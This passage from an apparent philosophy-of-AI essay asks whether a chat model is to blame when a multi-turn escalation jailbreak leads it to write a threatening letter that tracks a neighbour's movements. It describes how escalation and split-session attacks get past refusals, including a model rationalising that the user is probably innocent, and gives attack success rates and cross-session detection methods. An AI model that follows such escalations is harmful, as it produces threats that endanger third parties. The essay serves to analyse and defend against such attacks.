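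To tell whether a model was wrong to comply at the end of an escalation, we have to check whether the earlier turns justify the final request. A dispute about noise, for example, justifies a firm letter but not telling a woman that somebody is tracking her.

### The user's aim and the finished text

The calculation is about what the user wants, which the model can only infer. But the model can read the letter directly, and unless the conversation is about fiction, the letter at turn 4 is a threat whether the user is malicious, joking or just furious.

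The charge is much stronger about the text than about the user's aim. A model may be reasoning well when it judges the user probably innocent, but if it treats the letter as an ordinary complaint, it is wrong about words it is producing itself, whoever the user is. That makes it very odd that, in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, the probe tended to rate an unchanged answer as less harmful when more history came before it.

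Some escalations end in an answer that is not clearly harmful. Suppose the last answer had been an accurate timetable of when a certain house is empty, which either a dog walker or a burglar could use. The timetable is harmful only if someone misuses it, so the model would have to rely on its estimate of the user's aim. If it put the chance of a harmful aim at 20% or less, it could reasonably help. Such an escalation is much closer to a split-session attack, even though the model can see the whole conversation.

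Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, ignores what users say they want. It keeps a list for each user, across sessions, of the components of a known attack that the model has given them, and raises an alarm when the list contains enough components. It caught 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for the detector that judged each session separately.

The improvement came from pooling information that no single session contained. But an expert has to list the components in advance, so the system can't detect an attack nobody has thought of. It also assumes the attacker stays on one account.

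### When sessions share a memory

The contrast between one session and several is clear only if no information passes between the sessions. Even in Isak and Dressman's experiment, a later session sometimes received the finished output of an earlier one, though never the conversation that produced it. If a user pasted the timetable into a new session and asked the model to work it into a complaint, the model would have most of the information needed to recognize the problem.

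Some assistants also store information about a user and add it to later conversations. Isak and Dressman left memory out of their tests because it would have stopped the sessions from being independent. They think memory could help a defender by providing one convenient place to check what a user has gathered, but it could also let a compromise in one session carry over into the next.

The visibility argument depends on how much of the earlier material reaches the context. If the assistant feeds back the full transcripts, the separate conversations are effectively one session and the argument applies in full. If it feeds back only a short note that the user is in a dispute about noise, the model receives the innocent part of the story and nothing about the timetable. In the calculation, a memory that preserved the evidence from two of the four earlier messages would leave the probability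 at 2.6% when the last message arrived, instead of 19.6%.

Cases where the model has a searchable archive are harder to classify. The timetable isn't in the context, and nothing in the conversation prompts the model to search for it, but the model could find it by searching. That makes the missing information easier to get than in an ordinary split-session attack.

Researchers could also use memory to test whether the model complies because it lacks information. They could run the same split attack several times and vary only how much of the earlier sessions the assistant's memory returns. If missing information explains the compliance, the model should refuse more often as the memory becomes more complete. Isak and Dressman's lower success rate within a single conversation suggests that this would happen to some extent. If the model still complied with everything restored, missing information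 would no longer explain its compliance.

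## Does having the whole conversation in view make the model blameworthy?

At turn 4 of the neighbour case, the model writes a threat with every earlier turn still visible to it. If a person had done this, we would ask whether she had noticed that the letter had become a threat, and we would probably blame her less if she hadn't. If we ask the same about a model, we assume that a model can deserve blame, which many philosophers deny.

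### If the model is only an instrument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that only an agent with commitments can be morally responsible. Someone who makes a promise understands that she has to keep it, and can later admit that she broke it. Keshet thinks this requires thoughts that mean something to the person who has them. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who look at it. He thinks the same is true of language models, including those that reason before they answer. A model may refuse on one try and comply on the next, which he attributes to randomness rather than choice.

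On this view, we can criticise the letter as a bad product, but the model has done nothing blameworthy.

Part of Keshet's description of training doesn't fit chat models. He writes that models learn by predicting the next token of existing text, and that sampling plays no part in training. But the reward stage of refusal training uses answers that the model samples itself. Imitating text is therefore only part of how a chat model learns to refuse, though this doesn't show that the model has commitments.

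If the model is an instrument, the blame falls on people. Keshet lists designers, deployers, users and institutions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which discusses AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, draws an analogy with the law on people who act for someone else. By that analogy, whoever delegates a task remains responsible for its foreseeable results. A user who plans an escalation is clearly responsible by this standard, since he wanted the result. A user who is really upset about noise and gets angrier with each draft may not have planned anything, but he can still read the letter before he sends it.

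Developers can also foresee this kind of letter, though not the particular ones. Crescendo has been public since 2024, so a developer releasing a chat model today can hardly claim not to know that such attacks work. How much blame the developer deserves depends on what it did about them and on the burden that more protection would have placed on innocent users.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of responsibility gaps, in which an AI agent causes harm and nobody can find a person or company to answer for it. Escalation jailbreaks rarely leave nobody to hold responsible, because someone started the conversation, even if a second model wrote the messages.

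Other philosophers think an AI system could be a moral agent. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), they think this requires a sufficiently complex organisation that supports rationality, interaction and normative judgement. Even if they are right and a chat model qualifies, it would be blameworthy only if it knew enough about what it was doing.

### What an agent has to be aware of

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition asks whether the agent acted freely, and the epistemic condition asks what she knew or was in a position to know. Fernando Rudy-Hiller illustrates the second in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). John presses a button on a wall, which starts the treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. There are four things John might need to be aware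 of before we can blame him, and each has a counterpart in the neighbour case:

| Awareness of | John | The model at turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The act | He is starting a treadmill with Mary on it | It is writing a threat |
| Its moral significance | This is wrong, or this will hurt her | This is wrong, or this will frighten her |
| Its consequences | Someone could get injured | The neighbour could come to fear her own home |
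| Alternatives | He could leave the button alone | It could refuse, or leave out her movements |

Philosophers disagree about what John must believe or foresee to be blameworthy for injuring Mary. Some think he must believe that his act is wrong, while others think he only needs to be aware of what makes it wrong, such as the fact that it will hurt Mary. They also disagree about whether he must foresee this exact kind of injury or only some harm.

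An escalation makes the first kind of awareness especially difficult. The letter is a threat, but it is also a stronger version of the previous draft. The model could be aware that it is writing a stronger draft without being aware that it is writing a threat, just as John might know that he is pressing a button but think it is a light switch.

The awareness needed for blame doesn't have to be knowledge. In an example from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't know it's arsenic, but he believes it is and seems just as blameworthy as if he had known. Similarly, a model that correctly took the letter for a threat on poor evidence couldn't use the poor evidence as an excuse.

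Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, tested whether ordinary people share the intuition that not knowing the facts is an excuse. They asked 1,070 people about a passenger who stays seated on a full train when someone on crutches gets on. The passenger was awake in one version and asleep in the other. People were more likely to blame the passenger who was awake and to forgive the one who was asleep, although they generally agreed that even the sleeping passenger ought to give up his seat.

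The sleeper is like a model in a split-session attack, which never receives the facts that matter. A model in an escalation attack is more like a passenger who is awake and facing the crutches but absorbed in a book. Philosophers disagree most about this kind of passenger, but the survey didn't include one.

### Present to mind, or stored and unused

Part of the disagreement is about whether a belief must be conscious when you act for it to make you blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman argues that it must. He thinks you are to blame only if a belief that you were doing wrong played some part in your reasons for acting. In his view, a belief you aren't thinking of can't play any part, because you can't intend either to follow it or to ignore it.

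His opponents reply that beliefs affect our reasons all the time without our thinking of them. Someone who decides to take a break in the park is partly relying on the belief that the park is pleasant, even if she is only thinking about needing a rest. Ishtiyaque Haji gives the example of Tara, who believes she shouldn't drink a third gin and tonic but drinks it without thinking of that belief. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could also avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing.

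Unlike Tara, a model can't be excused on the grounds that it forgot turn 2, because turn 2 is part of its input each time it answers. The standard examples of forgetting, such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy, therefore have no close parallel here unless the software has removed or summarised some of the earlier text. But the judgement that the user's and model's words now amount to a threat may not be in the context. The model has to form that judgement itself, and nobody in the conversation gives it a reason to stop and do so.

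It is also unclear what "present to mind" means for a model. The nearest candidate is probably the J-space, the part of the activations that Gurnee and colleagues found to hold concepts a model is ready to mention and reason with. If "threat" appeared there while the model was writing the letter, it would resemble a conscious belief, at least in its effects. A sign of harm that only a probe could find would be closer to a stored belief.

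The model may not even have a stored belief that the letter is a threat. Tara already believes that she shouldn't have another drink. Someone who has never considered whether a picture is hanging straight, but would see that it isn't as soon as anyone asked, is only ready to form a belief about it. A paused copy of the model that called the letter a threat when asked might be reporting a belief it already had or forming one in response to the question, so its answer wouldn't settle whether the model meets even the weaker version of the epistemic condition.

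### Blame only for knowing wrongdoing

Zimmerman, Rosen and Neil Levy defend the most demanding version. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. We can't choose our beliefs directly, so she is to blame for the ignorance only if she is to blame for something she did earlier that caused it, such as throwing away the instructions unread.
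3. She is to blame for that earlier act only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing.
4. If she didn't know, the question arises again about a still earlier act.

The chain can end in blame only where someone acts while consciously believing that, all things considered, she shouldn't. The best argument for this view is based on fairness. Levy says we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from what they believe. If nothing a person believes counts against an act, she could avoid it only by luck.

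On this view, a model that shows no sign of concern as the conversation escalates is excused. If its knowledge is fragmented, so that it would identify the threat only when asked, that knowledge doesn't justify blaming it, because it wasn't present at the time.

A model that writes down a concern and then helps looks much guiltier, but even this is often not enough to make it blameworthy. Rosen distinguishes someone who acts against her own firm judgement from an ordinary weak-willed person, who loses confidence in her judgement at the last moment and persuades herself that the alternative is just as reasonable. In Mao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 usually did something like what the weak-willed person does, deciding that a warning would be enough or that the user was probably innocent. It may then no longer have judged that helping was wrong all things considered, so Zimmerman and Rosen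 would have to look further back for grounds to blame it.

At turn 3, the model added the neighbour's comings and goings to the letter, and that draft helped to hide what happened at turn 4. To blame the model for this, we would have to show that it knew at turn 3 that it was doing wrong. Otherwise we have to trace its inattention back to a cause, which is presumably its training. We would then soon reach something other people did, whereas with a person we would reach something she did earlier in life.

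The main objection is that this view excuses almost everyone. Levy and Zimmerman accept that people rarely do wrong while knowing so clearly that it is wrong, and Rosen thinks we can never be confident that a particular person did. Most philosophers take this result as a sign that some step in the argument is wrong. William FitzPatrick points out that guilt, shame and attempts at concealment are often good evidence that people knew they were doing wrong.

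A milder version accepts most of the argument but also counts stored beliefs, or beliefs weaker than "this is wrong". Alexander Guerrero thinks that someone who knows she might be doing something seriously wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if she never decides that it is wrong. His main principle, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, is that if you know that you don't know whether a creature has significant moral status, it is blameworthy to kill it unless you believe that something of great moral importance compels you to.

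Guerrero defends his principle only for killing. A similar principle would make an escalated model much easier to blame, because the model would need only to register a serious risk that the letter was a threat. An agent that registered this risk and carried on couldn't use uncertainty as an excuse. A risk that the user means harm is a weaker basis for blame, because most people who send the same messages may be innocent, and helping them isn't wrong.

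### Blame for what the model could have noticed

George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller think people can be to blame for something they never noticed. In Sher's best-known example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for several hours, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She did nothing wrong by leaving it for a few minutes, and she isn't indifferent to it. Many people still blame her, because she could and should have remembered.

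This is the best argument for the view, since blaming people only for what they knew would excuse her completely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three requirements: the agent must have the capacity to notice, must have had a fair opportunity to use it, and should have noticed.

Here fragmented knowledge counts against the model, though it excused the model on Zimmerman's account. If the model identifies the threat whenever someone asks, it has the capacity to notice, and it had the whole conversation in view. A model that can't identify the threat even when asked has a much better excuse. Llama 3.3 may have that excuse for many of the jailbreaks it missed in Hu and colleagues' test.

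Whether the model had a fair opportunity is less clear. Alessandra had several hours in which she might have remembered the dog. A model that answers without written reasoning begins its reply after a fixed amount of computation, with no pause to reconsider. One that reasons first has a much better opportunity. The user may also have designed the conversation to make the threat hard to notice, and we usually blame the victim of a skilled fraud less than someone who was merely careless.

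Levy's main objection concerns the idea of a capacity that someone has but doesn't use. Sher explains it by saying that Alessandra would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations, but it is unclear which situations are suitable. If she would rarely have remembered during a dispute like that one, it is odd to say that she could have. And if remembering once in a while is enough, Sher's view implies that people are to blame for lapses that almost anyone would have had.

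We can only guess how a person would act in these other situations, but researchers can run the same conversation with a model hundreds of times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model calls the letter a threat in 95 of 100 runs when someone asks, and stops on its own in 5 of 100 runs when nobody asks. Its capacity to notice looks excellent if we count the first set of runs and very poor if we count only the second. Even with perfect measurements, the verdict on a fragmented system depends on which runs we think are relevant.

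Sher and his allies could reply that the model should notice threats without being asked, so only the runs in which it isn't asked should count. But by that measure the model is less capable, and so easier to excuse. If they also count the runs in which it is asked, they have to explain why a model that was never asked is to blame for failing to do what it can do when asked.

### Blame for what the letter expresses

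A third group, including Matthew Talbert, Elizabeth Harman and Nomy Arpaly, thinks blame depends on whether an act expresses a lack of regard for other people. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for the slave, even if he has never heard anyone suggest that slavery is wrong. This is the view's strongest example, because it seems perverse to excuse the slaveholder because he saw nothing wrong with the beating.

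Most of these philosophers still think blame requires awareness of the facts. A slaveholder knows that he is beating someone. If the escalated model doesn't register that the letter is threatening, writing it doesn't express contempt for the neighbour. If the model does register this and still writes the letter, it doesn't matter whether it also thinks that threats are wrong.

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) apply this approach to machines. They imagine a self-driving taxi, Tesber, whose main goal is profit. Tesber detects a man lying in a narrow lane, calculates that running him over would be the quickest option and that nobody would find out, and drives on. If a human driver did the same, we would blame them for not caring about the man. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber doesn't care about him either, in more than a metaphorical sense.

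They explain caring in terms of intrinsic desires, which are desires for something in its own right. On the theory they borrow from Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, a system intrinsically desires an outcome if representing that outcome makes a learning signal more likely. The signal then strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. A taxi that learns from its profits as it drives would therefore desire profit. It has no intrinsic desire to do what is right, which explains why it runs the man over.

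This theory fits chat models less easily. Their weights usually stay fixed while they talk to users, so no learning signal changes them during the conversation. The theory might imply that the model had desires during training but has none once deployed. Altehenger and colleagues also discuss accounts that treat desires as dispositions to act, which are more favourable to the idea that a deployed model has desires.

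Another difference is that Tesber is indifferent throughout, while a chat model would probably refuse if the user openly asked for a letter to frighten his neighbour. The model seems to give her interests some weight when the request is open and none when it isn't. If its knowledge is fragmented, the simplest explanation is that it didn't notice the threat, in which case the letter is weak evidence of how much it cares about her.

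Angela Smith thinks that what we fail to notice can also reveal what we care about. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday, for example, may not care much about the friend. A researcher could test the model for this kind of indifference by adding a spelling mistake and a wrong date to the draft at turn 3, along with the neighbour's movements. If the model corrected the mistakes but overlooked the threat, its failure would look more like indifference. If it missed all three, the failure would look more like a general weakness in checking its own drafts.

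The main objection to this view is also that it is unfair. Miller, in *The Epistemic Condition*, describes four people who believe that some human beings are fit to be slaves. One deliberately cultivated the belief, one absorbed it from his culture, one acquired it when someone secretly altered his brain, and the last came into existence a moment ago already holding it. If we judge them only by their attitudes, all four are equally blameworthy. Miller thinks this is clearly wrong, at least about the last two.

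A chat model resembles those last two more than the first. Other people produced whatever concern or indifference it has, and it had no fair chance to acquire a different attitude.

Altehenger and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by claiming only that it can be accurate to judge a system negatively for what it does and to disapprove of its conduct. They don't claim that the system deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation, and their kind of blame doesn't involve anger or resentment. They argue that people who blame a system in this way can still protest against the act, signal a commitment to certain values, and start a conversation with others about what happened. It is hard to call this unfair, but it is also so mild that many defenders of the instrument view could probably accept most of it without calling it blame.

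### Looking away on purpose

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court set two requirements for wilful blindness: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The law then treats him much as if he had known.

Miller's bookkeeper is a moral version of this, though his suspicion is weaker than the court requires. He works for a shipping company and notices odd entries in his spreadsheets. It occurs to him that his employer may be smuggling something, but he puts the thought out of his mind. The company is in fact trafficking people. He doesn't know this, but his ignorance is a poor excuse because he chose not to find out, and that choice is the best argument for blaming people who look away.

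An escalated model could meet the first requirement. Suppose its reasoning at turn 3 includes the remark that it is odd for a noise complaint to mention when somebody leaves home. The model then has the beginnings of a suspicion. It is less clear what avoiding learning more would mean for the model. The bookkeeper could have opened a file or asked a colleague, but in an escalation all the earlier steps are already in the context, so the model has no equivalent of an unopened file. It only fails to draw a conclusion, which is carelessness unless something shows that it avoided the conclusion on purpose.

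The closest evidence of wilful blindness is a case in which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that the user might be a student. This is more like self-deception, since the model replaces an unwelcome conclusion with a more convenient one. The legal idea of wilful blindness better fits a model that can search an archive of earlier sessions, suspects that one of them explains the request, and decides not to search.

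Fragmentation makes the charge harder to prove, because the same agent, in the same state, must both have the suspicion and avoid it. If the software discards written reasoning between turns, the model at turn 4 still has the letter but has lost the suspicion. It can't be avoiding a thought it no longer has, so forgetting could be a real excuse.

A common objection to treating wilful blindness as knowledge is that it exaggerates the blame. Miller thinks the bookkeeper is less blameworthy than if he had known about the trafficking, because he suspected only smuggling and so showed less disregard for the victims. For the same reason, a model that registered something slightly odd about a timetable would deserve less blame than one that recognised a threat and wrote it anyway.

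The four positions disagree most about the model whose knowledge is fragmented:

| Position | Identifies the threat only when asked | Notes the threat, then helps | Can't identify it even when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing wrongdoing | Excused | To blame if it still judges helping wrong | Excused |
| Could have noticed | To blame if it had a fair opportunity | To blame | Excused |
| Lack of regard | To blame only if missing it shows indifference | To blame | Usually excused |
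| Wilful blindness | Excused without an earlier suspicion | Not needed, since the model knew | Excused without an earlier suspicion |

### People led by small steps

We can test these verdicts on people who did wrong in gradual steps, with all their earlier steps in view. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) told 40 participants to punish another person's mistakes with electric shocks, in what they thought was a study of learning. The shock machine had 30 switches, labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and each shock was to be stronger than the last. The victim was an actor and received no shocks.

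Twenty-six participants went all the way to the top, at 450 volts, and 14 stopped earlier. According to the Open University, all 40 reached 300 volts, the twentieth switch. Five refused to go beyond it, four gave one more shock, and another five stopped before the end. (Milgram's later article, *The Perils of Obedience*, gives 25 instead of 26, probably because it describes a version in which the victim demanded aloud to be freed.)

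In Milgram's experiment, 65% of participants gave the highest shock. The psychiatrists he consulted had predicted about one person in a thousand, and Yale students had predicted 1.2%, according to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*.

Milgram didn't test what people would do if the experimenter ordered a 450-volt shock at the start, so his results can't separate the effect of small steps from the effect of a scientist insisting that the experiment continue. A jailbreak study that tested escalation but not a direct request would have the same limitation.

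Later research supports part of the finding and complicates the rest. Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment* describes a partial replication by Jerry Burger in 2009, which he stopped at 150 volts, the tenth of the 30 switches, for ethical reasons. About 70% of participants had obeyed up to that point. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed records from Milgram's archive and found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Some obedient participants may have continued because they suspected the shocks weren't real.

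That matters for the epistemic condition, because a participant who sincerely believed nobody was being hurt has a good excuse, while one who only hoped so is closer to Guerrero's reckless agent. A participant who was sure the pain was real and carried on knew what he was doing. If we are lenient towards him, it is mainly because he was under pressure, which falls under the control condition.

Freedman and Fraser did include a direct request for comparison in their 1966 experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect. In the first, they phoned women and asked a few questions about household products. Three days later, they asked to send a team of men to spend two hours going through the women's cupboards. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the large request. In the second experiment, 17% of people agreed to put a large, ugly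 road safety sign on their lawn when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small safe-driving sign two weeks earlier.

People whose first small favour involved a different issue and a different kind of task also agreed to the large sign nearly half the time. This is hard to explain if people were only being consistent about road safety. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect across later studies, so the original figures probably overstate it.

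Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* adds that the technique fails when the same person makes both requests, but it worked in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, where the same caller made both. If it did fail in such cases, it would be a poor model for a jailbreak, in which one user makes every request within minutes. These experiments show that a small first step can affect people's choices without hiding any facts from them. We can't directly infer from them whom to excuse, because letting someone put a road sign on your lawn isn't wrong.

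Gino and Bazerman (2009) addressed noticing more directly. In four laboratory studies, participants checked other people's work for cheating, for instance by approving or rejecting estimates of how much money was in a jar. They were less likely to object when the estimates became dishonest gradually than when the change was abrupt. The researchers attributed this partly to people's failure to notice slow changes.

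The 2009 result is probably the closest human parallel to an escalation, since people were more likely to accept a change made in small steps than the same change made all at once. However, it needs independent confirmation, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four of her papers. The 2009 paper was not among them, and she denies the findings.

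We wouldn't excuse a professional auditor for approving inflated accounts just because they had been growing slowly for years, since we employ auditors to detect this. We would be more forgiving of a clerk who passed along the same accounts and had no duty to check them. Sher, Clarke and Rudy-Hiller would judge the two cases this way, because what people should notice depends on their obligations. Small steps seem to reduce blame, at least for people who had no special duty to watch for them, but they rarely remove it when the final act is obviously harmful.

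Miller discusses a slower kind of erosion, using Manuel Vargas's example of Jeff, who made himself insensitive as a teenager to be popular and, as an adult, insults someone without realising it. Teenage Jeff couldn't have foreseen that particular insult, but he might have foreseen that he would become the kind of person who insults people. Most of us would still blame him. He had years to notice and change, whereas the model in the neighbour case had four turns.

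### Where the comparison with people fails

A common explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect is that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful and want to live up to that image. Escalation may work on models without any such self-image, since most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacks still worked when nothing marked the earlier answers as the model's own. A person would presumably feel much less bound by somebody else's correspondence than by their own. In this respect, the model is more like Gino and Bazerman's checkers, who judged other people's work.

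The model is also under different pressure from Milgram's participants. We sympathize with them largely because they had to defy an authority who was in the room. A model in a polite conversation about a letter faces no comparable authority. Training may have given it a strong tendency to continue a task, but we don't know whether resisting that tendency is at all difficult or unpleasant for it.

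Blame can also change what a person does next. Someone who learns that he went to 450 volts in Milgram's obedience experiment may be more careful for the rest of his life. A user's reproach affects a model's answers only while it stays in the context, and the next user gets the same model. A lasting change requires the developer to retrain the model or alter the system around it, so blame meant to improve behaviour has to reach the developer.

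Many copies of a model also run at once. When Alessandra forgets her dog, it may be the only time she ever does such a thing, so she can fairly call it a lapse. A model's developer can measure how often the model fails and predict roughly how many failures there will be, even though no single copy could have foreseen its own. At the 18% success rate that Crescendo reached against GPT-5 under Zhang and colleagues' strictest conditions, 1,000 similar attempts would produce about 180 harmful answers.
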